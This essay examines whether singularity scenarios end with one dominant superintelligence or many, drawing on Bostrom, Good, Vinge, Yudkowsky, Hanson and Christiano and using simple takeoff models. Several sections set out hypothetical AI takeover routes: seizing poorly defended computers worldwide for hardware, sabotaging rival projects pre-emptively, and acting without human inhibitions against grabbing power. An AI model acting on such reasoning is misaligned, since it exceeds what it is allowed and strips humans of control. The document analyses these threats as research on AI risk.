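# One dominant superintelligence or many: why singularity scenarios centre on a single AI, and the case against it

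## What a singleton is and how it entered thinking about the singularity

A singleton, in writing about the long-term future, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to stop anything that might threaten its supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, introduced the term. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because many accounts of a technological singularity (roughly, the moment when machines smarter than people take over making smarter machines) end with one AI in charge and no rival able to stop it. Other writers find that ending unlikely and expect many AIs of comparable power, each keeping the others in check, much as states do now.

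### The basic terms

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence, along with book learning. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires the machine to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

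An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by each generation of AI helping to make the next. Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than any human will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than humans can. Since humans designed it, it can design a machine better than itself, and that machine can do the same. If each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

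People often confuse the intelligence explosion with the speed explosion, though either could happen without the other. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, never exceeds four years, although, as Chalmers grants, physical limits would stop the process well before infinite speed. Both arguments describe a line of machines designing their successors, but neither establishes whether there will be one such line or many.

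Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. Guesses about its length vary enormously. Bostrom's 2009 essay describes a version that takes weeks or hours, while Chalmers, who wanted a conservative figure, allowed decades for each step past human level. A takeoff is local if it happens inside one project or system while the rest of the world stays behind. The lead is the amount of time by which the most advanced project is ahead of the next one. A six-month lead matters far more in a takeoff that lasts a week than in one that lasts thirty years.

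A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The level needed depends on the competition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Having the advantage is also different from using it. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, separates whether any project will get a decisive strategic advantage from whether that project will then form a singleton. Commenters under her post argued about whether the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, though it did not try. One thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered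 from losing much of its territory, army and industry, and would have recovered from such an attack too.

A multipolar outcome is a lasting situation in which several agents hold power and none can override the rest. Five closely matched companies may make the world multipolar for now, but if one of them wins the race next year, the outcome is not multipolar.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a note that a journal printed the following year, borrows the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In Bostrom's definition, the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space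 colonies or alien civilizations within reach. A universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom's definition covers more than machines. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a "transcending upload", by which he means a human mind transferred to a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent. A singleton could also arise if all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, because Bostrom would count them together as one agency even if nobody gave orders.

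He explains how a moral code could also create a singleton. The code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts have an interest in joining, and the code spreads to everyone. If it is prescriptive enough to make world society act in a coordinated, goal-directed way, then world society is a singleton.

A singleton also does not have to be uniform internally. It could contain a great variety of agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and those agents or their elected representatives could decide what it does. A superintelligent machine in the top position might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost impossible to notice from day to day. On Bostrom's account, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that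 a world of independent powers might never solve. He did not think this made every singleton good, since a bad one would ruin a whole civilization at once. By his 2014 book, this ability had become the definition. In Grace's summary of the book, a singleton is a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

A concept this broad is useful for asking where history as a whole is heading, but much less useful for predicting what AI will do. An argument that the world will end up with a singleton doesn't necessarily show that one AI will dominate, because the singleton could be a treaty organization or a very successful moral code.

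### One system, one agent, one ruler

The phrase "a single superintelligence" can mean a piece of software, an actor or a government, and writers easily shift from one meaning to another.

A single AI system is a particular set of code and trained weights, and it can run as a million copies at once. Grace points out that the copies of an AI might together outdo the rest of humanity combined and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control different copies. If rival banks, armies and ministries all run the same model against each other, they are using one AI system but do not form a single power.

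Something is one agent if it acts in a coordinated way toward one set of goals. Systems running the same software don't necessarily do this, as the rival ministries show, while separately built systems with the same values might act together without conflict. Being one agent also doesn't depend on being powerful, since an ordinary person is one.

A singleton is an agency that no rival can displace, and it need not be an AI. In *Existential Risks*, his 2002 survey of threats to humanity's future, Bostrom considered a small group of people who control the first superintelligence, select its goals and use it to form a world government. In that scenario the group rules, with the superintelligence as its tool. Grace makes the related point that the group working on a project may be very different in size from the group that controls it.

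Bostrom's definition depends only on whether a single authority rules the world. Billions of different AIs could be part of a singleton if they all answered to one authority, and a world could be multipolar even if every organization in it ran the same model. The question "one AI or many?" therefore has no clear answer until someone says whether they are counting programs, agents or governments. Most of the dispute is about the number of governments.

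### From Good to Bostrom

Early writers on machine takeover did not insist on a single machine. Alan Turing, for example, referred to thinking machines in the plural. He predicted in 1951 that they would soon outstrip human powers and said that people should expect "the machines to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas).

Later writers most often quote the statistician I. J. Good's statement of the idea. He had described it in 1959, by Muehlhauser's account, and gave it its famous form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, an "intelligence explosion" would follow,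 and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine" would be the last thing people ever had to invent, so long as it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

The word "first" in that sentence has probably done much to focus attention on a single machine. But Good's argument is about how the first machine affects human inventors, who have nothing left to do once it exists. It does not address how that machine would relate to a second one that another laboratory finishes a month later. Predicting a single winner requires the further assumption that the first machine gets so far ahead in that month that the second can never matter, and Good's passage does not make that assumption.

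The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the event its popular name and was, if anything, further from the picture of one AI. He listed four ways technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might grow so intimate that their users count as superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain directly. Only the first looks much like the lone machine of later scenarios, and even there Vinge used the plural "computers". He also doubted that minds would stay separate enough to count. He asked what happens "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when a self can grow or shrink to fit the problem in front of it.

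Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a scenario with a single winner. It supposes that uploading comes before human-level AI. Someone uploads a mind, runs it faster, adds hardware and streamlines its architecture. Eventually the enhanced mind can work out how to make itself smarter, and its successor is even better at doing so. If this runaway self-improvement is sudden, one upload could become superhuman while everyone else stays at a roughly human level. It could then invent new technologies rapidly and, if it wished, prevent anyone else from uploading. This is a local takeoff that ends in world domination, and almost all of it depends on the self-improvement being sudden.

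In the same year Bostrom published some informal remarks on singletons, which he wrote up in the 2005 note. The note lists a breakthrough in AI as one of several routes to a singleton, alongside molecular nanotechnology and slow political integration. The 2009 essay links speed with number, describing the transition to superintelligence as possibly "abrupt and singular, or more gradual and multi-polar". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom dropped the word "singularity", which he considered hopelessly confused, and replaced it with a chain of more precise questions. One chapter covers how fast an intelligence explosion would go. The next considers whether the frontrunner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and ends with a section on how that advantage could lead to a singleton.

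### Three claims that sound alike

When someone calls the singleton the central case, they may mean any of these:

1. One AI wins soon after takeoff.
2. Some singleton forms eventually, by whatever route.
3. A singleton is the most useful case to analyse, whatever its probability.

An early win by one AI would itself produce a singleton, so nobody can consistently think the early win more likely than an eventual singleton. But someone could give the early win one chance in twenty and still think it very likely that the world will unite under some authority within a thousand years. Whether the early win deserves study is a separate question, since people routinely study unlikely events that would be disastrous. The two predictions also depend on different evidence. Figures showing that today's AI companies are closely matched are relevant to who wins soon after takeoff but have almost no bearing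 on what political order exists in 2500.

Bostrom has defended the early win only conditionally. According to Grace's summary of his 2014 book, he argues that a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its lead over the others is big enough, and that a faster takeoff makes the lead bigger. He has gone further on the eventual singleton. His singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one. In 2005 he called this an open question but "more likely true than not", largely because of the long historical trend toward larger political units. The hypothesis does not require AI. None of the three claims follows from Good's passage, Vinge's essay or Chalmers's argument for an explosion. Chalmers also lists "an arms race of warring machines" among the dangers, which would require more than one machine.

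Writers more often imply the claim about usefulness through their choice of subject than state it outright. In the preface to his 2014 book, Bostrom says he will study the choices open to a superintelligent agent that gains a decisive advantage. He warns that humanity will probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it. Multipolar scenarios get one chapter of fifteen, about 26 of some 260 pages, and the last third of that chapter is about how a world of many powers might later become a singleton.

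Until recently, most of the writing that followed also assumed a single winner, sometimes with an argument and often by simply talking about "the AI" and what it would want. That was easier to do when one laboratory seemed to be years ahead than it is now that several are close together. Not everyone agreed. Grace's 2014 post gave space to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who started from the view that new technologies usually spread through the whole world before any small group can use them to dominate. He thought a jump in productivity large enough to break this pattern was conceivable but unlikely. In the comments he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He did not expect changes that abrupt, but said the scenario still seemed worth thinking about.

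## The case that the first superintelligence outruns every rival

Since Christiano and Bostrom differ mainly over how abruptly AI will improve, the case for an early winner is mostly a case about speed. It has four steps:

1. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve AI, and this feedback loop starts in one project before it starts anywhere else.
2. The loop runs faster than rivals can copy its results.
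3. The gap grows into a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The AI uses that advantage to stop everyone else.

If all four hold, one AI wins soon after takeoff. In 2014 Grace noted that people who reject this conclusion often do so because they doubt that a single project could become more capable than the whole world in less than a month.

### Yudkowsky's feedback loop

The best-known advocate of a fast, local takeoff is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008 he debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, which the institute later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a sound effect for an AI whose abilities shoot up.

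*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one of the posts from the debate, compares improving intelligence to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the bond's owner spends the interest, their total takings grow linearly. If they use it to buy more bonds, their wealth grows exponentially. Humans have reinvested their discoveries in better tools and more knowledge for thousands of years, but never in better brains. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms improves the thing that does the research. Human progress has been roughly exponential with brains that stayed the same, so Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if progress stayed on that curve once the researchers were improving too.

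Yudkowsky concluded that such a loop would either peter out, because improvements stop leading to further improvements, or "go FOOM". A gentle takeoff would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate. One reader pointed out that exponential growth can have any rate, so the equation doesn't separate slow growth from fast. Another asked how Yudkowsky could call a six-month takeoff unlikely when he also thought that nobody could calculate the trajectory. He answered that an astronomer can estimate how small a target is without knowing where a particular asteroid will go, and that the range of speeds humans would find gentle is a very small target. This reply is reasonable if the process might start at any speed. But, as a reader also pointed out, human researchers do all the early work, so AI improvement starts at human speed and has to accelerate from there.

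In the discussion of *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky conceded that most AIs would not take off, and that a self-improvement loop can get stuck "for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. His example was the self-optimizing compiler. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and it can translate itself. The result is a faster compiler that produces the same code as before, so the improvement ends there. He expected the real takeoff to begin when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook as well as its own source code. A reader replied that this might give people years or decades of warning.

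*Hard Takeoff* also describes how a slow loop could suddenly become a fast one. In its example, an AI running on a thousand processors works out that its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds a legal way to rent a huge number. Yudkowsky supposes that this gives the AI 10,000 times as much hardware but makes it only ten times faster at improving itself. The fifty years still shrink to five, and every later improvement also runs on the extra hardware.

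Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed this as a question of what return an AI gets when it invests its thinking in becoming better at thinking. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new neutrons, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky wanted to show that a tiny difference in returns can separate a process that people can control from one that they can't. He said that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent.

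He then described three cases. If returns are poor, AI progress stalls and humans remain cheaper than machines for most skilled work. If returns are about what the world economy gets now, growth speeds up gradually and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of it. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If returns are much higher, the first AI to get them quickly pulls ahead by rewriting its software and acquiring more hardware, long before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

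High returns don't by themselves produce a single winner. Yudkowsky allows in his paper that the intelligence explosion might happen across a global population of AIs. His reasons for expecting one project to pull away are clearest in a comment exchange with Hanson, who had listed the conditions under which the best competitor beats the second best by a wide margin. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this partly explained why human brains took over the world while Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team built tools for building better tools, did not. He also argued that many groups can use the same good design at once, but an AI that seizes the world's badly defended computers can keep other AIs out of them.

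### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns are high comes from human ancestry. By his figures, chimpanzees and humans share 95 per cent of their DNA, and their brains have much the same gross anatomy, yet humans can do vastly more. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, also from 2008, he guessed that one improvement had led to another in the human line, with skill at modelling other apes, for instance, leading to better modelling of oneself.

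Yudkowsky also argued from the rate of brain growth that intelligence does not have steeply diminishing returns. Hominid brains grew about fivefold over about five million years. If returns had diminished steeply, each further gain in intelligence would have needed an exponentially larger brain or exponentially more time, and the record shows neither. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a longer analysis came out about the same. A successful AI might grow much faster than brains did, spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

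The evidence is weaker than it looks, as Yudkowsky partly admitted. He said that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because a few million years leave time for many separate adaptations. Human ancestors might also have become more curious rather than more able, in which case AI development might show no such jump. And the argument concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, while engineers may get stuck on quite different problems.

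The comparison with chimpanzees is also a problematic basis for predicting a single winner. Humans pulled ahead as a species, not as one individual, because they all had roughly the same brain, and they formed competing tribes and later competing states. The comparison suggests that one kind of mind can leave another far behind, but two AI projects a few months apart are likely to be building the same kind.

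Yudkowsky would probably answer that this understates what one very large mind could do. In *Hard Takeoff* he argued that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not like one scientist who has absorbed everything the thousand have read. If he is right, a project that scales up a single mind could beat rivals that own more hardware in total but divide it among smaller minds. He also complained that people who think groups are superior have never observed a hundred humans compete against one mind with a brain fifty times human size, though he hadn't observed this either.

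### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put the argument in a more general form, in two chapters of *Superintelligence*. He writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom says the expression is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities. Still, it implies that takeoff could be fast if the effort rises steeply or if the system becomes easier to improve.

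Bostrom expects the effort that goes into improving the system to rise. At first it comes mostly from the project's own staff and from the rest of the world's research, and both are likely to grow once the system starts to look promising. The system itself contributes more as it gets better, and it reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover when it contributes more than everyone else combined. After that, any gain in the system's ability also increases the effort going into its next improvement.

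Grace inferred from this that a project has little chance to break away until its AI does most of the work. Before the crossover, most of the project's progress comes from outside it, which suggests that the outside world is progressing about as fast.

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. A single missing idea might be holding the AI back, so that it jumps past human ability as soon as someone has the idea. Or enough hardware may already exist to run vast numbers of copies at high speed. He also imagines an AI that understands text about as well as a ten-year-old but reads fast enough to absorb the Library of Congress within a few weeks, after which it knows more than any human.

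That last reason has not held up well. Language models read a large part of the internet while still well below human level in most respects, so this gain came early and went to every large developer. Bostrom was more prescient about an exception to his hardware argument, warning that the first human-level AI might come from a large project running on expensive supercomputers, which nobody can cheaply multiply by a thousand. AI has developed much more like that than like a clever program on a desktop computer. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, but that a slow one was still possible.

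He also worked through an illustrative example. Suppose that steady outside effort alone doubles a system's capability every 18 months, and that the system gets easier to improve as it gets better. At the crossover, the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else combined, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Just under 18 months after the crossover, capability has grown a thousandfold, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity, though physical limits would prevent that. Without the system's own contribution, capability would only have doubled in that time.

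### Why a project close behind may still lose

Bostrom argues that a race can stop being competitive even while two projects are taking off at the same time. Suppose it takes a year to get from human level to superintelligence, with the crossover after nine months and the explosive part in the last three. One project starts six months before the next. When it finishes, the second project is at month six of its own takeoff, still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom compares this to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first gets over the top and starts down the other side.

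This suggests that the shape of the takeoff matters as well as its length. A simple model makes the point exact. Let *I* be capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = k·I^p

where *k* is a constant and *p* is the returns exponent. It is easy to get from Bostrom's fraction to this equation. If the AI does all its own research, effort is proportional to *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, *p* = 1. If recalcitrance halves each time capability doubles, *p* = 2, which is what happens late in Bostrom's 18-month example and also in the speed explosion that Chalmers described. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of capability, *p* = ½.

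Suppose two identical projects start four months apart. The second is always where the first was four months earlier, so the ratio of the first to the second is *I*(*t*) / *I*(*t* − 4), with *t* in months.

With *p* = 1, growth is exponential, and the ratio stays constant at 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. With *p* = 2, the solution is *I* = 1/(k(*T* − *t*)), which becomes infinite at a finite time *T*, the blow-up. The ratio is 1 + 4/(*T* − *t*), which grows without limit as the blow-up approaches. With *p* = ½, capability grows as the square of the time since the start, and the ratio, (*t*/(*t* − 4))², shrinks towards 1.

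| Exponent | Situation of the leader | Leader's capability divided by the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| p = ½ | 8 months after starting | 4 |
| p = ½ | 40 months after starting | 1.23 |
| p = 1 | doubling every 12 months | 1.26, constant |
| p = 1 | doubling every month | 16, constant |
| p = 1 | doubling every week | about 170,000, constant |
| p = 2 | 12 months before its blow-up | 1.33 |
| p = 2 | 1 month before its blow-up | 5 |
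| p = 2 | 1 day before its blow-up | about 120 |

The lead is four months in every row, but the gap in capability depends on the doubling time. If capability doubles once a year, the leader stays 26 per cent ahead forever, which seems too small a lead for world domination. If it doubles every week, the leader is so far ahead that the two projects hardly seem to be rivals. The exponent *p* is 1 in both cases, so judging whether a lead is dangerous requires knowing the doubling time as well as the exponent.

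The model partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that a gentle takeoff is an unlikely coincidence, because only *p* = 1 exactly gives steady exponential growth. But if the exponent is only slightly above 1, growth takes a long time to look different from an exponential. With *p* = 1.1, the blow-up arrives after about fifteen times the length of the first doubling. If that doubling takes a year, the blow-up comes about fifteen years from the start, and for most of that time the curve looks much like ordinary exponential growth.

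In this model, no project wins permanently. With *p* = 2, the second project reaches its own blow-up exactly four months after the first. If the leader does nothing with its superiority during those four months, it will then have an equal.

### What the model leaves out

The two projects in the model never affect each other. Real ones do, and most of the ways they do so help the follower.

Diffusion is the most obvious force that helps rivals catch up. Ideas leak, staff change jobs and researchers publish. Just seeing that something is possible encourages others to try it. Bostrom compares the leader to a cyclist riding into a headwind while followers shelter behind. But he argues that the followers' advantage needn't grow as the gap widens. A cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter, and a project that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries even when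 it hears about them. He also thinks an AI would keep secrets better than a company does, because its parts would have no private interests and so couldn't be bribed or hired away.

Theft is a bigger problem for this argument than Bostrom's chapter suggests. He says that a rival who watches the leader closely might still need many months to switch to the leader's approach. A commenter on Grace's post asked why the rival couldn't run a copy of the leader's code. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, or might own different hardware. Neither seems like a reason for a long delay. A trained AI is a file, and a rival that steals it and has enough computers to run it closes most of the gap at once. The leader would need extremely good security before its AI was clever enough to help provide it.

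Rival projects also buy similar chips and learn from the same published research, so an improvement in either helps them all. If the leader sells access to its AI, its rivals can use that AI to improve their own. Grace thought the leader's situation would usually make it obvious whether to sell access or keep the AI to itself. She suggested that the inventor of writing probably should not have kept it secret in the hope of taking over the world, even though writing must have looked like a good way to speed up further progress.

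Finally, there are physical limits. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) points out that an AI whose software is already efficient can improve further only by getting more resources or better hardware. Better hardware may depend on physical experiments, which take as long as the materials take to react, however fast the AI thinks. In the model, the leader stops when it reaches a ceiling on capability, and the follower reaches the same ceiling four months later. The ratio rises steeply and then falls back to 1.

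A few of the factors the model leaves out would help the leader. Success attracts money and talent, and a sufficiently advanced leader could sabotage the others. On balance, though, the model probably exaggerates how wide the gap between two real projects would grow before one acted against the other.

### How large a gap is large enough

By Takahashi's standard, a leader has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. This requires predicting what they will do, and for many problems the computation needed grows exponentially with the problem's size. Ten times the computing power therefore improves prediction only slightly. Takahashi concludes that a slight edge makes little difference and that a singleton would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else.

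Christiano reached a similar answer from economics. In his contribution to Grace's post, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. If this means, very roughly, being 10,000 times as capable as the next project, then with a four-month lead and *p* = 1, capability would have to double about every nine days. With *p* = 2, the leader reaches that level of advantage only in the last eighteen minutes before the blow-up, and by then growth has almost certainly hit some physical limit. So even explosive growth may not turn a four-month lead into so large an advantage, unless it is extraordinarily fast.

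One commenter thought Christiano was asking for too much, since a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole economy if overpowering the world's main armies would be enough, or if it can steal faster than others can produce. Christiano replied that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else. He thought governments were more likely to seize an AI company's assets than the company was to seize theirs.

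Kokotajlo (2019) thinks one project could win even without a sudden takeoff. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes a conversation he has often had about this. The other person says that taking over the world would require a greater ability to innovate than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo agrees that a superintelligence would have this after an intelligence explosion. The usual response is that such an explosion is very unlikely, and that rivals only slightly weaker than the frontrunner would form coalitions against it.

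Takahashi describes a way around some of these difficulties. He assumes that technology normally spreads and that imbalances of power eventually even out, but this takes time. A project that gets ahead by luck, without any lasting advantage over its rivals, might grab resources or make a further breakthrough before they catch up, and its temporary lead could become permanent.

### Why the AI would use its advantage

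Bostrom cites the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted until 1949, as a possible example of an advantage that went unused. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it could build its own bomb. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and the monopoly ended without producing a singleton.

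Bostrom gives several reasons why people in this position hesitate, and he argues that an AI might not share them.

People usually value each additional unit of a resource less than the last. Bostrom observes that hardly anyone would stake everything they own on a fifty–fifty chance of doubling it, and that a state won't risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. The average gain from either gamble is zero, so an agent that valued every unit equally would be indifferent to them, and would accept if the odds were slightly better. An AI that wanted as much of something as possible could value resources this way, and might attempt a takeover that a government would consider reckless.

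People also follow rules and play roles. They settle for good enough results, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, and worry that a revolution will not turn out as promised. Bostrom says an AI needn't have these inhibitions, and a superintelligent one would have a clearer idea of what would happen.

Conspirators also have to fear each other. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred people who can seize power. Sixty of them could shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty could shut out the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Because anyone could be shut out, everyone has a reason not to start, whereas a single unified agent doesn't have this problem.

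Finally, conquest by nuclear war would have been horrific even for the winner. With enough technological superiority, an AI could perhaps disarm all other powers without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to give up their weapons.

These points mostly show that an AI could lack human inhibitions, but whether it would depends on how its developers train it. An AI trained on human writing and then trained to refuse certain requests might pick up a lot of human reluctance. The point about conspirators also holds only if the AI is a single agent. If it runs as a million copies doing different jobs, and the copies come to want different things, they have the same problem as the hundred people.

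The motive that seems hardest to avoid is pre-empting rivals. Suppose an AI has one goal for the world, and another project is four months from building an equally powerful AI with a different goal. Once the second AI exists, the first will have to compromise with it or fight it, perhaps forever, and might lose. Stopping that project now would be easy, but in four months it may be impossible. Even an AI with no love of power, devoted entirely to human welfare, would have the same reason to act if it expected the next one to be dangerous.

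A leading AI might pre-empt its rivals without a war. One commenter on Grace's post suggested that it could let other AIs exist as long as it could keep track of them and limit their power. If a project was about to cross that limit, the leading AI could sabotage the project's hardware without harming anybody, and the result would still be a singleton.

Everyone else has the same motive to strike first. A government that believes a project is about to gain control of the world has an excellent reason to nationalize or destroy it first. Bostrom expects states to do this if they see an intelligence explosion coming. So pre-emption favours the leading AI only if the takeoff is too fast or too secret for anyone else to act in time. The motive also doesn't always lead to a strike. The United States did not attack, even though it had a temporary lead over a hostile rival that was working on the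 same weapon, and famous intellectuals were urging it to.

An AI with limited goals might have even less reason to seek control of the world. If it wants to prove a particular theorem, or to keep one company's accounts in order, control would add almost nothing to its success, and trying to get it would risk failure and shutdown. An AI with several goals might have many that control would help with, but also want not to coerce people, and that could outweigh the rest. It might even value the existence of other AIs, or prefer trading with them to policing them. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky himself listed ambition as one of the things that determine who ends up dominant, and wrote that competitors who don't want a superior position will probably not get one.

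Defenders of the argument can reply that limited goals aren't necessarily safe. An AI that pursues one modest thing, but tries to be as certain as possible of getting and keeping it, could still benefit from removing anyone who might interfere. This reply doesn't apply to an AI that stops when success is likely enough, or that gives some weight to side effects. Nobody has shown that the first superintelligence will pursue certainty without limit, and the speed of the takeoff is no evidence either way.

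The AI may also have no plans of its own and do what its owners tell it. A company or a government would then decide whether to use the advantage, and it would have all the human reasons for hesitating that Bostrom describes. But one of those reasons would be much weaker than it was in 1945, because the AI might make conquest possible with little expense and no bloodshed.

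## The case that one agent forms even without a sudden takeoff

Even if AI improves gradually, governments see it coming, and no project is ever more capable than the rest of the world, one authority could still end up in charge of everything, though later than in a sudden takeoff. That would be enough to make Bostrom's singleton hypothesis true. Some reasons for believing the hypothesis have little to do with AI, while others concern AIs that gain power over several years or join together.

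### Why Bostrom expects the world to unite

Bostrom starts from history. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently they have added regional alliances and multinational organizations. If these groups keep getting bigger, eventually there will be only one.

The trend is convincing over ten thousand years but less so over the last hundred. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because the European empires and then the Soviet Union broke up. International organizations have also grown, but few of them can force a powerful member to act against its will, as a singleton must be able to do. Many past unions formed against a common enemy, which a united planet wouldn't have. The trend could stop at two or three great powers.

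Bostrom's next reason is that a divided world may be unable to solve some of its problems. His examples include arms races and a race to colonize space in which the competitors use up most of the resources they are competing for. One group might also use a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else, or evolutionary pressure might slowly produce a population nobody would have chosen. If these problems become more obvious, more people may want a singleton. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

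These examples also show that a solution can fall far short of the need. The two world wars each led to an international organization, but neither organization could overrule a great power. Bostrom calls them attempts at limited forms of world government, and he expects resistance if people think the drawbacks of creating a singleton would outweigh the benefits.

His remaining reason is that new technology could make the whole world easier to govern. Many agreements fail because nobody can check whether the other side is keeping them, and Bostrom expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to help with this. He also mentions mind control, which would remove the need for agreement. Cryptography has the opposite effect, because it lets people hide what they are doing from a central authority. He doesn't estimate how these effects balance out, so "more likely true than not" is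 his judgement.

### The asymmetry between one power and many

Even a weak tendency to unite could eventually produce one dominant agent, or singleton, if nobody can reverse the change, because a divided world would have to avoid unification every year. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton*, a framework for comparing takeoff arguments, says that multipolar situations can become singletons, "but singletons are always stable", because a singleton would have both the motive and the ability to suppress any new rival.

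Bostrom explains that a singleton might last much longer than an ordinary bad government because it has no neighbours. An ordinary state that ruins its economy may lose out to its competitors or be invaded, and its people can emigrate and can see that life is better next door. If a singleton also has surveillance good enough to stop challenges from within, it might last forever.

Suppose, for illustration, that a divided world has a 1 per cent chance each year of coming under one authority, and that singletons never fall. The chance that the world is still divided after *n* years is then 0.99^n. This falls to about 37 per cent after 100 years and less than 1 per cent after 500, even though the chance of unification in any one year stays at 1 per cent.

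The result depends on the yearly chance of uniting not falling too quickly. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every fifty years, about 48 per cent of worlds never unite, however long they last. If it falls more slowly, to half its initial value after 100 years, a third after 200 and so on, every world eventually unites, but 9 per cent are still divided after a thousand years.

Space travel is one reason to expect the chance of a single dominant AI to fall over time. Beren, an AI blogger who compared single-AI and many-AI futures in January 2026, thinks that war over interstellar distances mostly favours the defender, so once independent powers have settled different regions of space, it may be too late for anyone to unite them. But he also notes that one AI might keep the others from leaving the solar system, and so win nearly everything even with rivals still on Earth.

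The asymmetry argument also changes if singletons can fail, because it then depends mostly on how long they last. Suppose that a fraction *a* of divided worlds unites each year and a fraction *b* of singletons breaks up. In the long run, the share of worlds with a singleton settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 1 per cent, singletons would rule 91 per cent of worlds if they lasted a thousand years on average, but only a third if they lasted fifty.

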